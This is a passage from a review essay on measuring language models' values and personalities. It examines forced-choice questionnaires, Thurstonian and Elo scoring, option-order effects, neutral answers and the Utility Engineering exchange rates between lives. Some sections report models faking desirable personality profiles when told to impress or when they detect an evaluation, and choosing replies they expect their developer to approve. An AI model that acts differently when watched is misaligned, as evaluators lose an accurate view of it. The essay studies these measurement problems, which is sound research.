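With equal loadings, only the difference between the traits affects the choice, so no amount of data will separate the models. Unequal loadings help somewhat. A negative loading helps far more, because it makes the choice depend on the traits' sum instead of their difference. For example, a respondent might choose between "I tell the truth even when it hurts" and "Other people's feelings are not my problem". Honesty and kindness both push the respondent towards the first statement, so picking it suggests a high level of at least one of them.

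But anyone who wants to make a good impression would also pick the first statement. Psychologists call such pairs mixed-keyed because one statement counts towards its trait and the other against it. Pairs that measure the level well therefore tend to be easy to fake. Making the two statements equally attractive makes faking harder, but the choice then provides little information about the level.

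### How well the repair works

In the workplace questionnaire, Thurstonian scoring removed the most obvious distortions. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares averaged each person's 16 standardised trait scores to see whether anyone could be high or low overall. These averages ran from −1.56 to 1.44 with ratings, but only from −0.13 to 0.12 with ipsative scores. Thurstonian scores restored most of the range, from −1.22 to 1.03. With Thurstonian scores, dominance and agreeableness also formed separate components again, and all the significant correlations with workers' bonuses were positive.

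The improvement for individual traits was much smaller. The median correlation between a trait's forced-choice score and its rating score rose from 0.68 to 0.70. A wider range of averages also doesn't show that the right people received the high averages.

Schulte and colleagues tested this with simulated respondents, whose true traits they knew. They varied the number of traits from five to thirty, along with the sample size, the loadings, the correlations between traits and whether questions were mixed-keyed. With mixed keying, the estimated averages followed the true ones well. When all the statements counted towards their traits, the scores remained partly ipsative. The correlation between true and estimated averages then never exceeded 0.85, even with thirty traits and unusually high loadings, and it was low when the traits were unrelated, however many there were.

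Most of the information about level in those same-keyed questionnaires came from the scoring method's use of correlations between traits. If honesty and kindness usually go together in a population, the method can use evidence of high honesty to raise its estimate of kindness. This makes sense for a large population of people, but with a few dozen language models, many of them closely related, nobody knows the correlations well enough to rely on them.

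Precision was also a problem, as reliability stayed below 0.80 with realistic loadings. In the best realistic case without mixed keying, the margin of error for an average respondent was wide enough to cover 63 per cent of the population. Thurstonian scoring was usually more accurate than simple counting, but it has not always helped in real tests. Schulte and colleagues cite one study in which the simple scores predicted job performance at 0.38 on average, but the Thurstonian scores from the same questionnaire did not predict it.

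Evidence from real questionnaires points to the same trade-off. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) combined 49 samples that had matching forced-choice and rating measures of personality. Most of the forced-choice measures were partly ipsative, especially those that balanced the desirability of their statements. The more ipsative measures resisted faking better but had weaker construct validity. Thurstonian and similar scoring methods reduced the problem but did not remove it unless some of the blocks were unbalanced.

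The result can also depend on which statements are grouped in a block. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, simulated one respondent with three traits and nine statements, without noise. The second trait ranked first, last or in the middle, depending on which of three ways the statements were sorted into blocks. They then reanalysed a study in which people had compared 15 adjectives in every possible pair. Scores based on only some of the comparisons correlated with the full scores at 0.91 and 0.87 for two sets of blocks, but at −0.42 for a third. Chiu and colleagues avoided this risk in their abstract questions by pairing every value with every other. A survey that uses only some pairs should check that its ranking holds with a different selection of pairs.

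### What Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings can compare

Most value surveys of language models use simpler methods than Thurstonian item response theory, such as the Bradley–Terry model and the Elo ratings based on it. Bradley–Terry is close to the simplest version of Thurstone's model, but it uses a slightly different curve to turn differences between values' strengths into probabilities. Because the probabilities depend only on those differences, the choices can't determine where zero is. Researchers have to choose the zero point themselves, usually by setting the average strength, or one value's strength, to zero.

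If the average strength is set to zero, an Elo rating of 1500 means average for the list. Suppose honesty, kindness and loyalty have strengths of 1, 0 and −1, which gives honesty an Elo rating of 1674. If the researcher adds brevity, which is three units weaker than loyalty, the average falls and honesty's rating rises to 1847, even though neither the language model nor its preference for honesty over kindness has changed. Similarly, a person rated above 1500 on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard is above average for the people on the list, but the model may still place a low value on them.

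Elo ratings fitted separately to each language model are therefore ipsative. They can support a comparison of gaps, such as "Model A prefers honesty to kindness by a wider margin than model B does", but only if the models are equally noisy, because a wide gap may come from a strong preference or from very consistent answers. If a model answering with a single letter chooses honesty over kindness 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1, honesty leads by 147 Elo points, and halving the temperature doubles that lead to 294.

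Fitting all the language models together doesn't make their levels comparable if each has its own set of strengths, because adding a constant to all of one model's strengths still leaves its predicted choices unchanged. To compare levels, the survey needs an outside anchor, such as money or harm. Mixed-keyed questions could also help, provided the models answer honestly.

### Nine models told to make a good impression

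Okada and colleagues ran the most careful test so far of whether forced choices reduce faking by language models. They started with 98 statements from a public Big Five personality questionnaire, which covers agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. As a check, they also rated 100 personality adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

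An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching them as closely as possible on desirability. It paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", for example, and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself". The widest gap within any pair was 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, and the average was 0.03.

Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered as 50 invented characters with known personality profiles. For each character, each model rated the 60 statements separately and compared the 30 pairs on a seven-point bipolar scale. It did both twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Each model therefore gave four sets of answers per character, for 1,800 sets in all.

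Okada and colleagues scored the comparisons with a graded version of the Thurstonian model, which estimates how much utilities must differ to move an answer from one point on the scale to the next. They scored the ratings with a similar method for single statements. They measured faking as the average change in a trait between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across characters. A positive value meant a change in the desirable direction, which for neuroticism is a decrease.

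With ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. All 45 shifts were statistically significant and similar in size to those of people told to fake. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. Averaged across traits, most models' shifts with ratings were above 0.5, which Okada and colleagues advise avoiding. Matched pairs typically reduced the average shifts to below 0.5, though some models still shifted noticeably.

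A format could also reduce faking by making every character look the same, so Okada and colleagues checked the honest scores against the profiles they had assigned. Ratings usually recovered the profiles better, but most of the correlations for the pairs were still at least 0.5, which they consider acceptable. The comparison somewhat favored ratings, because there were 60 ratings and only 30 answers from the pairs. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings for recovering a character's profile under honest conditions, and matched pairs when a model may be trying to look good.

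This is strong evidence that matched pairs limit how far an instruction to impress can change the scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores are normative, as Okada and colleagues intend. Twelve of the 30 pairs are mixed-keyed, which should help to recover the level, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the only undesirable trait of the five. If we score it in reverse, as emotional stability, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. Okada and colleagues' scoring method also assumes that the five traits are uncorrelated, so it can't use the correlations that supplied most of the information about level in Schulte and colleagues' simulations.

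The recovery check also doesn't show whether the scores contain information about the absolute level of each trait. With neuroticism reversed, the traits that Okada and colleagues built into their characters correlate at about 0.31 on average. Under the mean-centring formula, even scores with no information about level could then correlate with the true profiles at about 0.74. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore compatible with entirely relative scores.

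The same limitation could explain part of the drop in faking. A character trying to impress becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm at once, which is mostly a change in level. Pairs that barely measure level would show little change, even if the model was trying just as hard to impress.

### From assigned personalities to a model's own values

Okada and colleagues suggest using matched pairs in value surveys too, but they tested personality in assigned characters, so applying their results to a model's own values is an inference. Each character had a known profile to check the answers against, but we have no such profile for the model itself. The models were also explicitly told to fake. Okada and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shifted towards desirable personality profiles when they detected an evaluation. Matched pairs may well reduce that kind of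 faking, but their experiment didn't test it.

Matching is also harder to justify for values than for personality statements. When researchers want to know whether a personality statement is accurate, its desirability is a nuisance. But Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal, so how desirable a model considers honesty is close to what researchers want to measure. If they asked the model to rate the desirability of values such as honesty and kindness, and kept only pairs with equal ratings, they might discard the differences they were looking for.

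A better approach would be to pair options that people find similarly desirable and see which the model prefers. For the wedding poem, people could rate several honest replies and several kind ones, and the survey could pair honest and kind replies with similar ratings. If the model still consistently chose honesty, that would show more than a general tendency to choose what sounds good. But matching on public approval can't rule out that the model has learned that its developer rewards honesty in particular and is choosing the reply it expects the developer to approve of.

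## How far do answers depend on option order, wording and permission to abstain?

Swapping two options, rewording a question or accepting "it depends" as an answer can reverse or erase a model's apparent preference. These changes usually affect the strength of a preference more than its direction. Models at the top and bottom of a ranking also tend to stay there, even when all the models' scores change.

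### The early warnings

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, varied which letter stood for each answer, and recorded the probability of each letter. On a two-option question, a model unaffected by the letters would pick "A" half the time, averaged over both orders. All the models departed substantially from this baseline, and many of the smaller ones nearly always chose the same letter, whichever answer it stood for. Averaged over the orders, base models' answers were close to an even split on every question.

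The questions were about things like sex and health insurance. A language model has neither, so an even split is arguably the right answer. The experiment shows how strongly a model can favor certain answer letters when it has no other basis for choosing, which makes it weaker evidence about values. Instruction-tuned models had a similar letter bias, but their averaged answers varied more from question to question.

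Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied how wording and the freedom not to answer affect responses to the Political Compass test. The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the answers but did not insist on a choice, the highest rate of usable answers among ten models was 75.8 per cent, and four models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals.

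They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the instructions included threats. A survey that needs such instructions partly measures how a model responds to pressure.

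Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the question, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's overall position on the test's map moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires, but it limits its conclusions to positions on this test.

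Röttger and colleagues also asked the two models to write something with a clear stance, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement shifted in the opposite direction. Random instability would have produced shifts in both directions, so much of the difference probably comes from a general tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format or to disagree in free text. The researchers recommend making claims about a model's opinions in particular settings rather than in general.

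Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied a similar test to cultural values. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). This threshold is low because country averages are fairly close together, but it is the relevant one for judging which country a model resembles.

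They also had models judge pairs of job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in different cultural tones, such as individualist or collectivist. When the models were asked to give reasons before rating the letters, the results changed on three of six cultural dimensions. Giving the models the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also changed the results on three dimensions, although none of these roles should favour one culture's tone.

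### How "always B" becomes a balanced view

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers, as the Center for AI Safety does for its dashboard. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) also averages over several wordings. But averaging can hide a model's tendency to pick a particular letter, and Won, Jang and Kim measured how often this happens in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026).

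In one study, nine models answered 18 purpose-written dilemmas in Korean, such as candour against care and stimulation against security. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order. In a dilemma between fairness and the greater total benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time. It therefore chose fairness in all 20 draws where fairness was B and in none of the 20 where it was A, an average of exactly 50 per cent. A model that was truly torn would have chosen fairness about ten times in each order and received about the same score. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and chose the same side 93 per cent of the time.

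Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders. They also calculated a concentration index, which researchers might read as a measure of how firmly a model commits. With P as the share of draws that favour one side of a dilemma, the index is

concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The score is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on every dilemma. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06, with all 18 dilemmas locked. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 with 11 locked, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with nine locked. The other six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95, with at most four locked dilemmas each.

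Across the nine models, the index and the locked share correlate at −0.986. Most of this correlation is arithmetic, as Won and colleagues explain. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. With 11 of 18 locked, Opus could score at most about 0.39 even if it were completely firm on the other seven. (The limit is approximate because a model can lean towards a letter without always giving it.) A model's firmness on its unlocked dilemmas is more informative. Opus averaged 0.62 on its seven and Sonnet 0.87 on its nine, so Sonnet in particular was far from indifferent.

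Some apparent locks are also just chance. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would have "A" as its most common letter in 20 draws with a probability of 0.412, and the same for "B", with ties making up the rest. The probability of the same majority in both orders is then

2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.34

or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above this, but Sonnet's nine are not (p ≈ 0.12).

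### What the average keeps and what it loses

A simple model shows why averaging protects the direction of a preference but not its size. Let d be the model's lean towards fairness and b its pull towards the letter B, and suppose the two add up in log-odds, as strengths do in the Bradley–Terry model. Then

P(fairness, when it is A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b))
P(fairness, when it is B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

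Without any letter habit, a lean of d = 1 would produce a choice of fairness 73 per cent of the time. With a strong habit of b = 5, the probabilities in the two option orders become 1.8 and 99.8 per cent, and their average is 50.8, which almost hides the lean. Under this model, the average is still above one half whenever d is positive, however large b is. Averaging the log-odds, −4 and 6, instead of the probabilities would recover the lean of 1 exactly. That requires access to the language model's probabilities, because 20 draws can't distinguish 99.8 per cent from 100.

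The same formulas imply that a dilemma locks when the letter habit is stronger than the lean, so a lock is compatible with a real but weak preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in choices between financial options, where position mattered mainly when the two options were close in value to the model. An order effect on one question may therefore be better evidence of how close the options were in value than of whether the model has preferences at all.

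Won and colleagues also rely on direction. They counted two models as disagreeing on a dilemma only if they fell on opposite sides of 0.5, each by more than 0.1. A model fully locked onto one letter sits at 0.5, so the lock can hide a disagreement but can't create one. DeepSeek, for example, disagreed with no other model because its answers hardly depended on the dilemmas. Grok 3 disagreed with five other models, and these reversals made up 73 to 88 per cent of its measured distance from each of them. With a stricter margin of 0.16, the range was 62 to 88 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain with only 18 dilemmas, but a letter habit doesn't explain the reversals.

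The tendency to choose an option by its position is probably modest in many current models. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models chose between two persuaders shown in random order, and 12 of them picked the first between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models, picked the second 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time. An overall share near half only partly rules out the tendency, because a model could stick to "A" on some questions and to "B" on others. Researchers therefore have to check each question separately, as Chen and colleagues did with their Reddit dilemmas.

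### Did reasoning remove the lock?

Won and colleagues repeated the survey under other conditions with the three models that had the most locked dilemmas. They had first reached the Claude models through a subscription program, which adds its own instructions, and DeepSeek through a similar intermediary. They then sent the questions directly to each developer's interface (API), and finally allowed the models to reason before answering.

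| Model | Through an intermediary | Direct, no reasoning | Direct, reasoning allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34; 11 locked | 0.66; 7 locked | 0.64; 4 locked |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48; 9 locked | 0.79; 5 locked | 0.67; 3 locked |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06; 18 locked | Not available | 0.63; 4 locked |

The lock fell at every step, but reasoning accounts for only part of the change. For the two Claude models, removing the intermediary raised concentration with reasoning still off, and allowing reasoning did not raise it further. DeepSeek changed the most, but both conditions changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even at the highest reasoning setting, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers.

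A later experiment with Claude Opus 5 raised the reasoning setting in five steps. The model went from never reasoning to reasoning before 21.8 per cent of its answers, but its concentration and lock did not change. Won and colleagues take this as evidence that too little reasoning did not cause their main result. The evidence is weak because Opus 5 had at most one locked dilemma even at the lowest setting, so there was little room for reasoning to reduce the number.

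Answers depend on the instructions surrounding a question. When the researchers added a generic system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) describing an AI agent, the share of draws favouring a given side changed by an average of 0.17 per dilemma for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. But the prompt did not bring Opus's answers closer to those it gave through the subscription program, so it remains unclear what in that program produced the lock. Survey researchers should at least report how they accessed each model and, next to any score near the middle, the share of locked questions.

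### Refusals that turn into answers

How Won and colleagues accessed Opus 4.8 also affected whether it would choose. When they questioned it directly, it declined 74 of 720 times, objecting, for instance, that a one-letter answer would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. It never declined when they used the subscription program, and the added system prompt also eliminated its refusals.

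Scoring software can also record refusals as choices. The researchers' original program searched each reply for an "A" or a "B" and counted whatever it found. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, including one that said it could not reduce the choice to A or B, but the program still extracted letters from them. This made the dilemma look locked, but it no longer did under a stricter rule that accepts only replies beginning with a letter.

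How often a model abstains also depends on the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma-2-9B abstained on 99.2 per cent of one set of yes-or-no questions, but on only 12.4 per cent of a set of two-option dilemmas. Llama-3.1-8B answered all the yes-or-no questions but abstained on 17 per cent of the dilemmas. Most of the other nine models almost never abstained on either set.

A model's ranking can disappear when the survey offers a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed utility engineering, reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" every time.

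Khan and colleagues conclude that the questions largely create the preferences they seem to reveal. That may be right, but the two results don't strictly conflict. A model with a very slight preference could reasonably report none, yet still favor the same side whenever it has to choose. It might also have learned in training that equal value is the proper answer. The experiment does show that the hierarchy alone can't support a claim that GPT-4o has a strong bias, because the same model didn't express that hierarchy when it had the option not to.

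### Letting models answer "equal" or "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* tested neutral answers on a larger scale, with 24 models and the values and dilemmas of LitmusValues. The researchers compared each model's stated ranking of the 16 values, based on abstract questions about which of two values matters more, with a ranking based on its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some conditions, the model could also answer that the two sides were equal or that it depended. The researchers excluded these neutral answers from the rankings.

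Models often chose the neutral options. In the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose a side, while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70 per cent of the time and the Mistral-3-8B models almost always gave neutral answers.

The agreement between the two rankings then depended on where neutral answers were available.

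| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the middle condition, more capable models also tended to show more agreement (a rank correlation of 0.58 among the 16 models with a capability score, p = 0.02). The other two conditions showed no such relationship.

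Some of the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 may come from the wording of the questions rather than from allowing neutral answers. The forced condition followed the LitmusValues procedure, in which one question asks which value is "more important to uphold". The questions with neutral options all ask which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

The neutral rates may also reflect where the options appeared. The researchers asked about each pair of values in both orders, but "equal" was always option C and "it depends" was always option D. A model that tended to answer "D" could therefore be mistaken for one whose choices depend on context. Moving the neutral options around would show how many of these answers stay the same.

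The researchers also tried to close the gap by telling each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas and instructing it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This seldom increased agreement and often reduced it, consistently so for the Claude models. One possible reason is that to follow the instruction, a model must decide which values each action serves, and the values it picks may differ from the labels Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned.

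### Does dropping neutral answers remove noise?

The researchers argue that neutral answers mark weak or undecided comparisons, and that leaving them out reveals the preferences a model really has. This argument has considerable merit. If honesty and kindness are nearly tied, a forced answer may depend on the option letter or the prompt template, and counting it adds noise to the ranking. GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries is an example of the misleading results that forced ties can produce.

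But dropping these answers also changes which comparisons count. The stated ranking orders values by the share of decided comparisons that each one wins. Suppose a model chooses privacy over creativity, adaptability and learning, but answers "it depends" when privacy is compared with any of the other 12 values. Privacy has then won all three of its decided comparisons, or 100 per cent. Suppose also that the model gives a decided answer when it compares truthfulness with each of the 14 values other than privacy, and that truthfulness wins 12 of these comparisons, or 86 per cent. Privacy ranks above truthfulness, although the model has only chosen it over values that are easy to beat. If the easy comparisons also produce the clearest choices in the dilemmas, removing the hard ones will raise agreement.

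The collapse in the last condition makes it hard to treat neutral answers as pure noise, because dropping noise from the dilemmas should have increased agreement there too. The collapse is probably due partly to a shortage of data. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model just below that limit would have only about 30 decided dilemmas left to rank 16 values. The remaining choices may also come from unusual dilemmas.

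A better test would examine a model's forced answers on the pairs of values where it had said "equal" or "it depends". Leaving those pairs out removes noise if the forced answers reverse when the order or wording changes, but it discards real information if they are steady and match what the model chooses in dilemmas. Until someone runs this test, the 0.7 is best read as agreement on the pairs where a model chose one value, alongside the share of pairs where it didn't.

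"It depends" can also be the most accurate answer. A sensible person asked whether honesty or kindness should take priority in general might well want to know the details of the situation first.

### Rankings of models that mostly held

The results from *GYROval* are more encouraging. This benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable options, that place models on two axes: from sacred to secular values and from obedient to "emancipative" ones, which favour personal choice and equality. The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles. The model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0, and 11 of them answered again in Russian and at a higher temperature. (Two of the 20 gave identical results, so there were effectively 19.)

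The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition, then measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W. For m rankings of n models, and ignoring ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S measures how unequal the models' rank totals are. If every condition gives the same ranking, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, W is about 1/m, which is 0.50 for two languages and 0.14 for seven topics. Because this chance level varies, the table also gives the average correlation between pairs of rankings, which is about zero by chance in every row.

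| What changed | W by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average correlation (emancipative; secular) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role (4) | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.65; 0.35 |
| Topic (7) | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59; 0.41 |
| Language (2) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90; 0.79 |
| Temperature (2) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97; 0.99 |

All eight values of W are well above chance. Rankings hardly changed with temperature and changed little with language. The claim that they held across roles has weaker support, especially on the secular axis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle moved a long way. On the emancipative axis, T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and fourth in another. On the secular axis, gpt-oss-120b ranked fourth in one role and 18th in another. Some of this movement occurs because each role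 has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not reach a correlation of 1. On the secular axis, the correlation between rankings across roles was 62 per cent of the attainable maximum, compared with 95 per cent across topics.

How stable the order seems depends on the standard used to judge it. *GYROval* cites a study by Trhlik and colleagues that found an average W of 0.66 for other traits across five contexts and concluded that model rankings were not invariant. *GYROval* reports similar figures for roles but concludes that the order is preserved, because it compares the figures with chance.

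The scores themselves varied widely with role and topic. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 per cent of the time when acting as an agent, but 80 per cent when judging someone else. Topic averages ranged from 55 per cent for science to 76 per cent for family. A statement such as "this model is 70 per cent emancipative" therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of roles and topics tested.

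Language seems to matter much less here than in the position-lock experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Translation into Russian shifted a model's total score by about 0.03 on average. In Won and colleagues' study, translation from Korean into English shifted the share of choices on a typical dilemma by 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the model, and reversed the preferred side on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a total score but not in an average of their sizes, so a model's overall score can be stable while many of its individual answers change.

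### The changes that GYROval left out

*GYROval* did not vary the wording of its instructions or the order of the options, and models could not choose a neutral answer. The earlier findings concern those changes, so *GYROval* doesn't contradict them.

The fixed option order is the most serious gap. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify the options automatically, the secular or emancipative option came second. The second option was also slightly longer on average and more cautiously worded. A model that habitually chose the second option would look secular and emancipative in every role, topic and language. This habit would raise the agreement between rankings, so high concordance could reflect the habit as well as stable values.

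The habit can't explain everything, since a model that only followed position would not have changed its answers so much between roles. It is also slightly reassuring that DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the three models that favoured the second option in *PerSo*, chose it about as often as the average model in *GYROval*. The researchers report that a pilot with both orders found no substantial effect, but they have no record of how many scenarios or models it included.

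The researchers could have tested for order effects without collecting more responses by swapping the options in half of the repetitions. Each model answered every scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0, and the typical model gave the same answer 99.5 per cent of the time, so its thousands of responses carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repetition to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The researchers now plan a second run for some of the models, with the options in both orders.

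## Do consistent choices show that a model has values?

Consistent choices are good evidence that a model ranks options in a stable order, at least when the options are far apart. They are much weaker evidence that this order reflects the model's values. A model could also rank options by how good they sound, or by what it expects a certain kind of person to say.

### The case for utilities

The best argument that consistency shows values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, called outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer "A" or "B".

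There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so a program selected which pairs to ask about. It focused on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance, and checked how well it predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were steadily more accurate for larger language models.

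Larger models also contradicted themselves less. A model's choices form a cycle when it prefers a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse, but a horse to a kayak. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers sampled each answer independently, so a model could not stay consistent by looking back at its earlier choices.

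Transitivity only requires an order. Mazeika and colleagues also tested something more demanding, which is whether the utility of a gamble L equals the average utility of its possible results:

U(L) = expected value of U(o), for outcomes o drawn from L

If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1, the average of the two. A model could rank all three correctly and still give the gamble a utility of 0.3. Larger models' utilities for gambles came closer to that average, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as for the result of a future election.

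Three further results suggest that the utilities are more than a summary of the letters a model chose. Linear formulas could predict them from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or relabelled the options. When models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

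### How to compute an exchange rate between lives

The study's best-known finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o never stated this rate. The researchers derived it from choices between outcomes that each involved some number of people, N, from some country, X. They estimated a utility for each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

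Here b_X is the utility of one life, and a_X determines how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. To find how many lives in country X match M lives in country Y, set the two utilities equal:

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

If both curves have the same slope, a, this gives

N / M = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

The exchange rate depends on the gap in utility between the countries divided by the slope, so a tiny preference can produce a dramatic rate if a model's choices depend little on the number of lives. Suppose every utility has a variance of 1. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.30, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 95 per cent of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the same rate requires a gap of only 0.23, and the model would make that choice 56 per cent of the time. The second model is nearly indifferent both between the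 countries and between saving one person and saving several.

If the slopes of two groups' fitted utility curves differ, the exchange rate between their lives also depends on how many lives are at stake. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get a single rate, and dropped any group whose utilities fitted the curve poorly.

The wording of the question is another problem. The prompt calls the options "observations" and its question is about the "implied" state of the world, so a model might treat them as two pieces of news. News that ten Nigerians have survived a terminal illness could imply that medical care is improving in a country that needs it, so a model could prefer that news without valuing Nigerians more. When a critic in an online discussion of the paper reworded the question, GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's preferences between nationalities and between religions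 became much weaker. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "no preference" whenever it could, which also suggests that the rates overstate its preferences.

matricejacobine, a mathematics student who defended the paper in the discussion, accepted that the rereading changes its conclusions about bias. The more important findings, on this view, survive: models have utilities that are consistent, become more so with size, and can be found inside the network. That seems right, since an exchange rate can be misleading even if the choices behind it are perfectly orderly.

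### The debate about forced answers

A broader objection in the same discussion was that forced choices may be poor evidence of anything else. A person asked to choose between two strange states of the world might find the question absurd, or want neither, and still pick a letter because they have to. Their answer could have essentially no connection with what they would do if they really faced the choice.

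One of the paper's authors replied that behavioural economists commonly force choices, and that the statistical model treats an indifferent respondent correctly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is a learned way of expressing indifference, and point out that averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

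The example shows an orderly preference behind the repeated letter. But an ordinary habit of choosing "A" would explain both the repetition and the better predictions, so the example doesn't show that the letter expresses anything.

matricejacobine argued that if the answers were arbitrary, they would not be so consistent. The critic replied that they might be consistent only within this narrow set-up. A long conversation with a thoughtful user, or instructions to act as someone's agent, might change them. The author agreed that assigning a persona changes a model's values, but said that they are stable within its default character. They hardly moved, for example, when the question came after long records of software work. The author had not considered that a model might adopt a user's views during a conversation, and thought this quite possible.

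The author also argued that hypothetical preferences matter in themselves, just as someone who says they hate people from a certain country is worrying even if they have never harmed any of them. The critic agreed that the preferences were worth studying, and objected mainly to the statement that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" lives.

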